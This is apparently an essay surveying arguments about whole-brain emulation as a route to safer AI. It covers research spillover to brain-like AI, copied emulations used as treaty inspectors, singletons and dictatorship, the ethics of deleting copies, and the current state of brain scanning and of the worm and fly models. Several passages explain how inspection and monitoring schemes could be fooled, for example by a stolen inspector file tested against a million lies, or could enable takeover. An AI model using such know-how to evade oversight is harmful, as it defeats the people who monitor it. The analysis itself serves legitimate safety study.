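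Benson-Tilsen considers several ways to avoid this and finds none of them convincing:

- **Keeping the work secret.** The project would last many years and need many specialists. Some of them would leave and take their knowledge with them, and even the news that something was possible would help competitors.
- **Copying the brain without understanding it.** Researchers would still have to build and test models of small parts, and anyone with the tools to copy a whole brain could copy a piece of one.
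- **Leaving out learning.** A project could reproduce only the fast electrical signals. The emulation might then behave like the original for half a minute, but it could not form new ideas or memories. Benson-Tilsen thinks it would be about as useful as a language model.
- **Filling the gaps with machine learning.** This would probably make the emulation more capable without making it more human, and its human character is the main reason for trusting it.

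The risk of brain-like AI changes the earlier calculation. Suppose emulations would cut the later risk from AI to 10 per cent. The chance of survival is then 81 per cent if emulation comes first (0.9 × 0.9), compared with 70 per cent for AI designed from scratch. If brain-like AI has only a 50 per cent chance of turning out well, then relative to AI designed from scratch, getting emulation first gains 11 percentage points and getting brain-like AI first loses 20. Promoting emulation would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of emulation coming first by nearly twice as much as it raised the chance of brain-like AI coming first.

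Benson-Tilsen agrees that neuroscience has contributed little to AI so far. He thinks this is because neuroscientists have learned little about the brain's algorithms, and he expects AI developers to use the findings once there are more. One reader of his post doubted this, because researchers can already record everything that happens inside a language model and still have no theory of how it thinks. Detailed brain data might be just as hard to interpret. But a developer might be able to enlarge a working piece of cortex and train it without a theory.

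### Eth's ranking and the case for neural probes

In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eth also considered brain-like AI the most dangerous route, but wanted emulation to come first.

| Route to AGI | Design | Human values built in | Eth's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | very messy | yes, those of the person scanned | safest |
| AI designed from scratch | cleanest | no | in between |
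| Brain-like AI | messy | no | most dangerous |

A graph of a design's safety against its similarity to the human brain would look like a J. Safety falls at first, because a messier design is harder to align with chosen values. It then rises steeply once the design copies the brain closely enough to have human values of its own.

Eth thought that small mistakes in an emulation would be tolerable, because brains cope well with minor damage, and that psychiatrists could screen emulations for antisocial tendencies. He also thought an emulation was unlikely to take over the world, since none of the world's seven billion human-level minds had done so. This argument is too reassuring, because none of those people could copy themselves or think a thousand times faster than everyone else.

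Eth replied to Bostrom that the danger of the second transition, from emulations to AGI, depends on who manages it. He argued that emulations of unusually able and ethical people would be the best possible team to develop AGI, and that they could give an AI much more feedback about human values than ordinary people could in the same time. If they could not make AGI safe, he reasoned, ordinary people would be even less likely to succeed. This is a good argument about the second transition, but it helps only if the first goes well, and Eth's optimism about the first depends partly on who gets scanned.

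Employers might make that choice. Eth drew on *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson's book about a world in which emulations do nearly all the work. Hanson expected the market to favour emulations that were patient, law-abiding and less prone to mistakes, traits that would help with safety. But he also expected fierce economic competition, and Eth recognised that companies might then treat safeguards as a luxury.

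Eth looked for research that would help emulation more than brain-like AI, and chose nanoscale neural probes. These devices, which did not yet exist, would record chemical and electrical activity at individual synapses throughout a living brain. He doubted that anyone could emulate a person without them. Neurons process information within their own branches and use about ten common chemical messengers and some 200 less common ones. Electron microscopes show only structure and destroy the brain, MRI scans are too coarse, and electrodes can follow only a few cells. Developers of brain-like AI could probably manage without this detail because they don't need to match a particular brain.

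Eth acknowledged that the probes would also speed up brain-like AI compared with AI designed from scratch. He thought this mattered less, because emulation and brain-like AI rely on similar science and would probably arrive close together, while AI designed from scratch might come much earlier or much later. Suppose brain-like AI was due in year 30 and emulation in year 32, and the probes brought brain-like AI forward by three years and emulation by six. Emulation would then arrive in year 26, a year before brain-like AI. The probes would therefore change which technology came first if AI designed from scratch was due in year 45, but not if it was due in year 15, because it would then arrive before both.

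### Byrnes's defence of connectomics

In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Steven Byrnes (2023), who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues for a different kind of brain research, which maps the connections between neurons. He distinguishes the brain's method of learning from what a particular brain has learned. The cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum learn from experience, so a map of an adult's cortex mostly records what that person has learned. In AI terms, the map contains the trained parameters and only indirect evidence about the training method. Neuroscientists have also published so much about the cortex that a complete map would add little to what AI developers can already find out.

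A map of the hypothalamus and brainstem would be much more useful. Byrnes believes that these regions contain hundreds of specialised circuits, some of which produce human social instincts. If AGI turns out to be brain-like, its developers may want to give it something like compassion, and they will need to know how those circuits work. Almost all the neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the learning regions instead. Byrnes therefore fears that people will discover how to build a brain-like AI before they know how to make it care about anyone. Cheap maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem would help researchers catch up.

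Maps would also make emulation more realistic. Byrnes expects people to understand the brain well enough to build brain-like AI before they can emulate a person. But if complete human connectomes had already been recorded by then, emulation might follow almost at once. With luck and very good secrecy, a project might have emulations for a few years before anyone else built a brain-like AI. Byrnes adds that emulation could still take years longer, because a connectome leaves out a lot of relevant chemistry and it might be impossible to transfer a person's memories without loss to the form that suits a computer.

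Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen disagree less than the titles of their posts suggest. In the comments on the 2026 post, Byrnes accepted its main point about projects that aim to create a true human emulation. Benson-Tilsen allowed that connectomics alone might be beneficial, though he still worried that publishing a connectome would make partial emulations easier. They mainly disagree about how much risk of speeding up AI to accept for knowledge that might help with alignment. Benson-Tilsen would rather delay AGI as long as possible. Byrnes doubts that anyone can delay it indefinitely, so he wants to start slow projects such as connectomics now.

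If Byrnes is right about connectomes, Eth's probes look more dangerous. A connectome shows a brain at one moment, whereas probes could record synapses changing as an animal learned. Those recordings would be some of the best possible evidence of how the brain learns, which is what a developer of brain-like AI most needs to know.

### How much would it speed up AI?

The April 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research before AGI would speed up AI by only about a day. The estimate assumes that neuroscience contributes little to AI progress and that emulation projects are a small part of neuroscience. The calculation is in an appendix. According to the author's note, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, mostly wrote the appendices, which are less polished than the main text.

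An average of one day could come from a small chance of a much larger effect, such as a 1-in-365 chance of bringing AGI forward by a year. Benson-Tilsen worries about this kind of case, and has in mind a project that gets much further than neuroscience has so far. But $100 million is unlikely to pay for such a project, so the memo's low figure is believable for a grant of that size, though it is a poor guide to a programme a hundred times larger.

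Other organisations already spend more than that on understanding the brain. According to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026), the start-up Flourish raised $500 million to reverse-engineer real neurons and build AI that runs on about as much power as a laptop. *Digital minds in 2025* reports that the Astera Institute plans to spend more than $600 million over ten years on research into how the brain produces conscious experience and intelligent behaviour.

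If these organisations are going to discover the brain's algorithms anyway, an emulation project adds less danger. Benson-Tilsen grants that it could even be worth racing to complete an emulation if Flourish or a similar group had found the algorithms but not yet turned them into a dangerous AI. But well-funded developers are now ready to use anything an emulation project publishes, which hardly anyone could have done in 2011.

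### After large language models

Salamon, Bostrom and Eth were writing before developers began to approach AGI through large language models, which don't fit neatly into Eth's ranking. He preferred AI designed from scratch to brain-like AI because its design would be cleaner. But nobody designs the inner workings of a language model. They emerge from training on enormous quantities of text, and researchers only partly understand them, so language models lack much of the advantage that Eth expected AI designed from scratch to have over brain-like AI.

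Eth asked how anyone could explain values such as fairness or happiness to a machine. Language models can already discuss both at length, but it is still uncertain whether a much more capable system would act on that knowledge.

The proposal's biggest problem is timing. If AGI is five to ten years away and emulation several decades, the race is no longer close, and Bostrom's condition for promoting emulation fails. Eth's argument for probes also loses its force, because AI that owes little to neuroscience is so far ahead that probes would not change which technology came first.

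Speed and copying are no longer unique to emulations either. A company can already run many copies of a language model at once and restart each from the same state to test it, as Salamon hoped to do with emulations. It could use these copies to make the most of its own lead. Emulations would still be more familiar, since nobody has known a language model from childhood or seen how it behaves over a lifetime, but that advantage depends on a very accurate copy.

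The danger of spillover is smaller while language models keep improving, since their developers don't need to know how the brain works. It would grow if the models stopped improving. In 2023 Byrnes expected this to happen before they could radically transform the world, though progress since then counts against his forecast. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute (2025), he discussed why brain-inspired methods might be the most plausible route to AGI. Even if language models keep improving, any AI company would want a method that learned from less data or used less power.

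One reader told Benson-Tilsen that spillover hardly matters, because AI companies are making rapid progress without it. He replied that the plan to rely on emulations assumes that human minds have some decisive ability that AI still lacks, and a project that gets this ability into a computer also gives AI developers what they were missing. Without such an ability, emulations would offer little except that people might trust them more.

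Emulation could still arrive before AGI if governments agreed to halt AGI development for several decades. But spillover from emulation research would do the most harm during such a halt. Benson-Tilsen fears that this research would keep producing ideas for building AGI, and inspectors can find large computing centres much more easily than new ideas. Governments that allowed emulation research during the halt would have to supervise neuroscience as well as AI.

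## Copied people as enforcers: Shulman's superorganisms and the dangers they bring

Governments that wanted to halt AGI would need inspectors they all trusted. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggested that emulation could supply them. He used *superorganism* to mean a group of related emulations whose members are ready to die for the group's shared aims, as worker bees die for a hive. He thought such groups could enforce almost any rule but could also make a tyranny permanent.

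### One tested person, many copies

Suppose a government wants an official who won't take bribes. It scans a volunteer with a good record and tests the emulation in staged situations where someone offers it money or threatens it. Examiners can also watch the software directly while the emulation decides. If they are satisfied, they save its state and start as many copies from that file as they need, each beginning with the same motives.

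The copies would soon start to differ. One might make friends with the people it supervises, and another might come to doubt the government. Shulman's solution is to delete each copy after a short period of work and start a fresh one from the saved file, so that no copy serves long enough to change.

This requires people who accept deletion, and Shulman thought some already would. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, whether or not the same individual continues. On such a view, replacing an emulation with a copy made the night before is no worse than waking up with no memory of a party. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person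 dies. Shulman recognised that this is only indirect evidence, because when a copy is deleted, its siblings from the same file remain but no duplicate of its latest state does. Other people might care more about a cause than about themselves. A soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies carried on her projects.

### Why selection might favour such groups

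Emulations that accepted deletion would also be more profitable. Salamon's two ways of getting more out of emulations are to restart one from its most productive moment and to copy whichever training works best. Both involve deleting large numbers of copies, which emulations that wanted to go on living would resist. Shulman thought the first might multiply output severalfold on short tasks.

In an unregulated market, owners would keep making copies until wages fell to the cost of running a copy. Suppose a computer rents for $100 a day and ordinary emulations earn just enough to pay for it. A lineage whose members each produce $120 worth of work a day can offer $110, so the ordinary emulations lose their computers.

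A country could outlaw this, but it might then fall behind. Shulman thought it possible that an economy of emulations would double every few weeks. If two economies started level and one doubled every three weeks and the other every four, the first would be about twenty times as large after a year. A country that allowed superorganisms might also be readier to fight. Shulman imagines two countries, either of which could destroy the other with a surprise attack but would lose 90 per cent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. That threat would hardly deter a superorganism, because it would regard what ordinary people see as a disaster as routine deletion, and at one doubling every three weeks it could replace its losses in about ten weeks.

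Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011). He observed that the parts of a single brain or a small team share values closely, but those of a species or nation much less so, probably because it is hard to keep values the same across a large system. Restarting everyone from one file would also hold back innovation. One copy might become an excellent lawyer and another an excellent engineer, but there may be no way to merge what they have learned into a single mind. Hanson thought property rights and contracts could provide most of the benefits Shulman described, since an emulation could agree before its creation to end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. He expected organisations somewhat larger than today's, but saw no reason for one to cover the world.

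These are good objections to the claim that superorganisms would take over the economy. They matter less for a police force, because a government can employ enforcers who are not the most productive workers available.

### Hanson's market with nobody in charge

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes the world he expects instead. "Ems", his word for emulations, compete for work with little regulation. Once a thousand scanned people are competing through their copies, almost all wages fall to within about four times the cost of the hardware. Most of the work is done by "spurs", copies that start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire when it is over. Biological humans cannot earn wages, but their wealth grows quickly and they live comfortably on the margins, rather like retired people today.

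Governments could prevent the fall in wages by regulating copying worldwide. Hanson thinks this would take strong surveillance, which is hard to manage, so his main scenario has no world authority. Emulated cities may still have strong rulers, who can think faster than their subjects and put their own spurs in positions of trust.

Both writers therefore expect short-lived copies. Hanson's serve whoever hires them, while Shulman's serve the aims of one group. Bryan Caplan, in a review on Econlib (2016), asked why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who are content to serve. If Caplan is right, ordinary competition would produce much of the obedience Shulman describes, and anyone who could pay could hire the obedient copies.

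Hanson's market would not end the acute risk period, since nobody in it could stop a group from building something catastrophic. He suggests it would last only a year or two in calendar time, though a typical emulation, running a thousand times faster than a human, would experience this as one or two thousand years. He also assumed that other AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived, and progress since 2016 has made that assumption very doubtful. Emulations could stabilise the world only if somebody organised them for that purpose.

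### Inspecting every large computing site

Suppose governments agree to ban AGI, and ten governments each insist on watching all of the world's 2,000 large computing sites (these figures are invented). Shulman's method for enforcing a treaty would work roughly as follows.

Each government chooses and tests one person. At every site, a sealed computer runs one copy of each of these ten people and gives them access to everything the site's machines are doing. The ten copies watch the same sensor readings, and any one of them can raise the alarm alone. Their messages must be short and public so nobody can hide a code in them. After eight hours they report, the computer deletes them, and ten fresh copies take over.

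Deleting the copies also protects secrets. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) proposes an inspector that has full access to a private computer, reports whether it has found a crime, and then discards its memories of the inspection. The inspector's program could be public, so every party could check how it works. A government that refuses foreign inspectors because they might be spies would have much less reason to refuse these.

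The scheme would need 20,000 copies at any moment, 60,000 a day and about 22 million a year. About 100,000 human inspectors could fill the same posts, allowing five for each round-the-clock post, and the world's armies already employ many millions of people. So for large computing sites, the main advantage of emulations is that governments can test them thoroughly and make them forget. The number of copies would matter more for closer supervision. Shulman imagines that a state could have one such copy for every other resident.

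The tests could be far more thorough than any job interview. If copies resisted all of 10,000 varied attempts at bribery, their true failure rate would probably be below 3 in 10,000. That could still mean thousands of corrupt inspectors a year if somebody tried to bribe every copy, but a briber would have to win over all ten at a site at once. Hanson adds that emulations who know about staged tests will suspect one whenever something unusual happens, which should make them especially reliable then.

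However, a copy that starts afresh every eight hours cannot notice a gradual change unless earlier copies leave it notes, and notes can leak secrets. A trick that fools one copy will fool every other copy from the same file, day after day, because none of them remembers it. Using copies of ten different people helps, but they all rely on the same sensors. They also can't inspect a site that nobody knows about, and Bostrom and Shulman warn that wider use of cryptography could make some things easier to hide. Emulations also need a lot of computing power, so a ban would have to exempt some of the hardware it was meant to control, and inspectors would have to watch that hardware too.

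### A single world authority

Shulman thought governments could extend these joint teams until many superorganisms together formed a *singleton*. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and controls major matters such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a machine, and its inhabitants could pursue very different goals, as they do in a liberal state.

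Any singleton could solve global coordination problems for as long as it lasted, such as stopping an arms race or keeping anyone from building AGI. It could also stop the competition between emulations, which worried Shulman just as much. Competing groups living close to subsistence would have to adopt any change to their minds that raised output, even one that risked insanity or altered their values. He therefore expected emulations to want a singleton themselves, though their values might no longer be human by the time they achieved one.

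If a single country adopts a ruinous system today, its people can leave, other countries can overtake or invade it, and reformers can point to places that do better. A bad singleton would face none of these checks. Bostrom suggests that a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it to reduce the danger. He also thinks a singleton might last forever if its surveillance and control over minds were good enough. Permanence would be welcome in a singleton that prevented disasters, but it would leave no way to correct a mistake about who ran it.

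### The same army for a dictator

Shulman wrote that copied officials could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Testing can confirm loyalty to a general as well as it can confirm loyalty to the law. Dictators today depend on soldiers and officials who sometimes refuse orders, and a coup needs many people to keep quiet. A copied army would remove both obstacles. A plotter who secretly replaced the saved file from which soldiers are copied would only have to wait for the next change of shift, when the army would routinely replace its soldiers with ones loyal to the plotter.

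Private wealth could become dangerous in a similar way. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), Eckersley, a computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, said that a billionaire who leads badly can do little with an organisation today, but an emulation with a thousand times the money could make a thousand times as many copies of itself, all sharing a goal. He feared that people with dangerous personalities might gain power this way, and that rival groups of emulations would have reason to attack first.

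Much would depend on who controlled the saved files. In the joint teams, no government could change the inspectors on its own, because copies from the other governments would always be present. But a country with a large lead would not need to accept such teams, and if economies doubled every few weeks, a small lead could become decisive within months. The treaty would therefore have to be in place before emulations became cheap.

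Copied officials who defend a constitution have to refuse unlawful orders, so they must be able to judge for themselves what is lawful. That makes them less predictable than officials who simply obey, and a government obsessed with reliability might avoid copying people who have this quality. Elections would also need new rules. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds to support any cause, a society must either limit their creation or give up one person, one vote.

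### Stolen computers and stolen people

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the risk depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation seems comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing power, but is more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing power is easy to steal.

Bostrom and Shulman explain that theft would be so tempting because an attacker can hack a population of emulations, replace them with its own and keep the production by leaving the hardware intact, whereas an invader who massacres a human population destroys the country's production. Copying a person without permission would also be a kind of kidnapping, and most of Hanson's emulations fear it because the thief could enslave or torture the copy.

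Biological humans could suffer in these conflicts even if nobody targeted them. If emulations live a hundred times as fast as humans do and have one violent upheaval per century of their own time, there would be one every calendar year. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security would require an extremely stable peace, so a society of emulations might need stabilising even more than the present world does.

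Theft of an inspector's file would be especially damaging to the inspection scheme. The thief could run the file in private and try a million different lies until one worked, then use that lie at every site where copies of that inspector were on duty.

Eckersley and Sandberg thought emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because computers would still be slower and its effects would be more gradual. They were less sure that it would help to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understood them, which would increase the number of emulations at the start. They tentatively favoured open research and publicly available software, provided people can keep the computers secure, but thought openness could make things worse if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. Their advice doesn't fit easily with a plan to enforce a ban. Openness would make it harder for one government to monopolise emulation,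 but it would also help every other government, and some criminals, to copy loyal followers of their own.

### What would the copies be owed?

The inspection scheme would end 22 million short lives a year. Hanson expects emulations to see this as choosing not to remember part of their lives rather than as death. Philosophers have only begun to work out how much a backup reduces the loss. *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* considers people whose backups are ten years old or date from childhood, and argues that deleting someone's backup wrongs her even if she never needs it. An inspector deleted after eight hours loses everything if each copy is a separate person, but only those eight hours if what matters is that somebody with the same memories and character carries on.

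Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, take the second possibility seriously. They imagine Emma, an emulation that a company makes by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers and then corrects by trial and error. The company lets Emma believe she has escaped, to see what she does. When she makes a bad choice, it erases her memory and adjusts her mind. It finds that she does office work most productively when she believes she has just returned from a pleasant holiday. Bradley and Saad list ten ways this treatment could wrong her, including destruction, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, confinement and the denial of any political voice. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such minds, and that developers should wait until they can resolve these problems. In their view, even a 1 per cent chance that Emma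 has interests like a human being's would require a justification.

An accurate copy of one trustworthy volunteer would need much less correction than Emma, and the volunteer could agree to the whole arrangement before the scan. But the copy would still be deceived in staged tests and imprisoned in a sealed computer. Bostrom and Shulman also doubt that consent is enough, because one unusually compliant person could agree to so much copying that the copies became an enormous exploited underclass.

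Consent is weakest when a copy changes its mind, for example if an inspector decides after seven hours that it wants to live. Shulman's scheme replaces copies often to remove any whose values have changed, so it would still delete the inspector on schedule. Governments could let each copy retire instead, and Hanson thinks retirement at a slow speed would be very cheap. But a retired inspector would remember what it had seen, so the governments would have to confine it or give up the secrecy that made the inspections acceptable.

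Defenders of the scheme could answer that all this is better than human extinction. Bradley and Saad distrust arguments of this kind because people have often used them to excuse atrocities against outsiders. They also argue that if every company reasons that it must mistreat emulations before a less scrupulous rival does, the companies create the race they fear. This argument has less force against a coalition trying to stop a race, but the coalition would still have to show that nothing less harmful would work. For 2,000 computing sites, 100,000 human inspectors might be enough. But human guards would be of little use against emulations that think a thousand times as fast, which would have nearly seventeen hours to plan while a guard looked away for a minute. The case for copied enforcers is therefore strongest in a world that already has emulations to police.

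## From fly to human: what whole-brain emulation requires and when it might arrive

Nobody has emulated even a worm yet, although researchers mapped a worm's nervous system forty years ago. The first detailed plan for emulating a human brain was *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, which Sandberg and Bostrom published in 2008. They wrote that a project would have to scan a brain, turn the images into a description of its neurons and connections, and run that description on a computer with a simulated body and surroundings.

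The difficulty of emulating a brain depends on how much detail is needed, and the roadmap listed eleven levels. At the coarsest level, software only imitates what whole brain regions do. Finer levels represent every neuron and when it fires, then the electrical currents in each neuron's branches, then the concentrations of chemicals. The finest levels track single molecules and finally quantum effects. Most experts at the roadmap's workshop thought that some level between neuron firing and chemical concentrations would be enough. This is still a guess, because the only way to find out is to build models and see whether they behave like the animal.

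The fullest account of the field today is the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, released as a preprint in October 2025 and in final form in January 2026. Max Schons, who led the project, and his co-authors also divide the work into three parts, but their first step is recording neurons in a living brain, followed by mapping the wiring and building the model. The recordings are necessary because a wiring map doesn't show how each neuron responds to the signals it receives. Schons and his co-authors estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation.

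### Scanning a brain

A useful map has to show individual synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. This takes a resolution of about 15 nanometres, but ordinary light microscopes blur together anything less than about 200 nanometres apart.

Electron microscopes are sharp enough if technicians first cut the brain into slices about 30 nanometres thick. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a mouse brain this way would take 20 microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million, according to Asimov Press. A human brain is about 2,400 times as large. The April 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition estimates that scanning one would take about 190,000 microscope-years.

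Expansion microscopy instead enlarges the brain tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can separate its synapses. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, then add water, which makes the gel swell and stretches the tissue to about twenty times its original width. The best method so far has an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 nanometres in depth. It took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, which is even slower than electron microscopy. Other light microscopes are 56 times as fast, but nobody has yet made them work with this preparation at a high enough resolution.

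| Method | Mouse brain (instrument-years) | Human brain (instrument-years) | Rough cost of a human scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 80–100 | 190,000 | $100 billion |
| Expansion microscopy as demonstrated | 370 | 900,000 | no estimate |
| Expansion microscopy with the faster microscopes | 7 | 16,000 | $4 billion |

The human figures come from the memo, and the mouse figures for expansion are calculated from the same speeds. The cheapest option depends on a combination that has been proposed but not yet put into practice, though it requires better engineering rather than a new scientific discovery.

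Expansion can also show some of the brain's chemistry. Two synapses with different receptor proteins may respond differently but look identical under an electron microscope. In expanded tissue, researchers can label four to six proteins at a time with fluorescent dyes, and up to about twenty over several rounds, though each round adds time and expense. Schons warns that an accurate model might need hundreds of these labels.

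To turn the images into a map, software follows each neuron from one image to the next. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together, and people have to correct the mistakes. Correcting a single mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. At that rate, the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would take 1.4 million people one year. Wellcome expected this proofreading to cost $7–21 billion, far more than the imaging.

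Proofreading has since become much cheaper. Google's tracing program PATHFINDER reduces the human work about 80-fold. The research non-profit E11 Bio gives each neuron its own combination of coloured protein labels, which makes neighbouring neurons easier to tell apart. Schons thinks researchers could use these methods and expansion microscopy to map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million.

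Researchers have mapped only small parts of mammal brains. The largest dense reconstruction from a mouse covers one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and researchers have proofread only a small fraction of its neurons. The largest human sample is also about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. By late 2025 researchers had fully proofread 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in that sample.

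Storage would be another large expense. The summary of the final *State of Brain Emulation 2025* report (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the raw images of a human brain at 1–1.4 zettabytes, or over a trillion gigabytes, which is half the preprint's figure. An emulation needs only a tiny part of this. If each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses takes about 100 bits to describe, the whole wiring diagram fits into about two petabytes, roughly half a million times less. Researchers could save a lot of money by deleting the images as they went along, but they could not then go back and look for a feature they had missed.

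### From milliseconds to weeks

A scan maps the brain's connections as they were when the person died. The rules for simulating the brain from that map have to come from functionalisation, and researchers understand them much better for fast processes than for slow ones.

| Timescale | What happens | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | A neuron adds up incoming signals and fires | Well-tested equations, but the necessary level of detail is uncertain |
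| Tenths of a second to seconds | Recent use briefly strengthens or weakens a synapse | Standard models exist |
| Minutes to hours | Synapses change strength for a long time | Models fit laboratory experiments but may fail for natural activity |
| Days to weeks | Synapses form and disappear | Least understood |

Most brain models cover only the first row or two and keep the long-term strength of every connection fixed. A brain stores lasting memories by changing its synapses, so these models can't form new ones. Suppose somebody scans a volunteer, runs such a model and tells it a visitor's name. The model could repeat the name while the signals were still travelling around the network, but once they died away, the network would be exactly as it was before. The model might still remember the volunteer's childhood, which shaped the synapses before the scan. According to the April 2026 memo,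 such a model should behave plausibly for seconds or minutes.

This would be useless for the plans in earlier sections. Salamon's emulated scientists would need to build on years of their own work. Even Shulman's inspectors, who would exist for only eight hours, would need to remember at the end of a shift what they saw at the start.

The slower rules are hard to find because the methods that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue, so researchers cannot scan a brain, let the animal learn something and scan the same brain again. Small errors in the rules could also have large effects. Lack of sleep and sedatives called benzodiazepines both interfere with forming memories without first changing the wiring diagram. By contrast, many people who lose a lot of brain tissue can still think and speak. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore be recognisable at first but drift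 away from the original person, as if it were permanently on a drug.

Researchers could look for the rules by growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them in a controlled way and examining their molecules afterwards. The memo estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. These estimates come from appendices that Claude mostly wrote, so they are only a rough guide. Nobody knows how many measurements are necessary, because nobody has tried to work out the complete rules for even one type of neuron, and the human brain has hundreds of types. Researchers could instead simulate the molecules inside a synapse, but this takes a huge amount of computing power. Simulating ten seconds of one chemical pathway in a single contact point on a neuron took about 2,400 processor-core hours. Researchers might have to find the rules only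 once, though, because most differences between individual brains are probably in the wiring.

Recordings from living brains would also help, but nobody has recorded every neuron at once in any animal. The best recordings cover about half the neurons in a worm, 80 per cent of the brain of a zebrafish larva and roughly 1 per cent of the neurons in a mouse. To get around this, the preprint of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests recording small animals as completely as possible, mapping the brains of the same individuals, and learning to predict how a neuron behaves from its shape and molecules. Researchers would then use what they learned to predict how mammalian neurons behave.

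A team from Harvard, Janelia Research Campus and Google has started on this with a zebrafish larva. After hundreds of trials, the team recorded the activity of about 70,000 neurons in one fish and then scanned that fish's brain. The project has cost over $10 million since 2019. No one knows whether predictions learned from a fish would work for a human brain.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* identifies the shortage of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models. In 2024, for example, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 GPUs. But they had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan about a million times too coarse to show single cells, and they gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of the connections it would have in a real brain.

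### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, has only 300 neurons. A computer chip from the 1980s could have run a simple model of all of them. Researchers finished the first map of its wiring in 1986 after 15 years of work, much of it spent tracing neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. The map combined data from several animals. Researchers later found that as many as 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms, even though the species is famous for its uniformity.

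OpenWorm, a volunteer project that started in 2011, built a simulated nervous system and connected it to a simulated body. The virtual worm can crawl, but signals go only from the neurons to the muscles, so nothing that happens to the body affects the neurons.

BAAIWorm, which a Chinese team introduced in 2024, also sends information from the body and its surroundings back to the simulated neurons. It models 136 neurons in fine detail, including 14 kinds of channel that carry electric current through a cell's surface, and a body with 96 muscles. The virtual worm zigzags towards food much as a real one does. When its developers removed the connections between neurons, it could no longer move forward properly.

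This is good evidence that the simulated network controls the movement, but weaker evidence that it works like a worm's. The developers compared only five model neurons directly with electrical recordings of real ones. They adjusted the connection strengths until the network's overall activity resembled recordings. BAAIWorm also leaves out more than half of a real worm's neurons and cannot learn, whereas a real worm can learn to associate a smell with food.

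A 2023 experiment helps explain why the wiring has not been enough. Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in living worms and measured how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring diagram predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no synapse with. No worm simulation yet includes neuropeptides, a large family of these chemicals. Worms rely on such signals unusually heavily, so the problem may be less severe in other animals.

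### What the fly model got right 91 per cent of the time

The most successful model based on wiring is of a fruit fly's brain. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues describe it in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). They started with an electron-microscope map and predictions of which chemical each neuron uses to signal. Each of the model's roughly 127,400 neurons adds up its incoming signals, gradually loses charge, and fires if it reaches a threshold. The neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit others. The researchers took every setting from earlier work except how strongly a single synapse affects the next neuron, which they adjusted themselves.

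They tested the model by activating neurons that detect sugar. In every simulation, the signals reached a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, this happened in only one simulation out of a hundred, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

The model also made a correct prediction that surprised the researchers. Earlier work had suggested that one little-understood group of taste neurons attracts flies to salt, but in the model these neurons discouraged feeding. When the researchers activated the same neurons in living flies, the flies became less willing to extend the proboscis for weak sugar solutions.

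In total, 91 per cent of the 164 predictions that the researchers could test agreed with experiments. The predictions concerned which neurons respond to a stimulus, trigger an action or are necessary for it, in the circuits for tasting food and cleaning the antennae. This widely repeated figure does not measure how much of a fly's behaviour the model reproduces, because the model had no body and did not behave.

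Even for these circuits, the figure makes the model look better than it is. In one large experiment, the researchers activated 106 types of neuron one at a time and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model was right about 101 of them, or 95 per cent. But only 14 types moved the proboscis, so a prediction of "no movement" every time would have been correct for 92 types, or 87 per cent. The model identified 10 of the 14 and wrongly predicted movement for only one other type, which is more informative than its 95 per cent accuracy. Without this experiment, its overall accuracy falls to 84 per cent.

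Two of the model's simplifications could explain many of its mistakes. Its neurons are silent until something activates them, so a neuron that inhibits others often has no activity to suppress. The model also leaves out neuropeptides, which at least one of the neurons it got wrong seems to use. Shiu and colleagues do not expect it to work well for circuits that depend heavily on spontaneous firing or neuropeptides.

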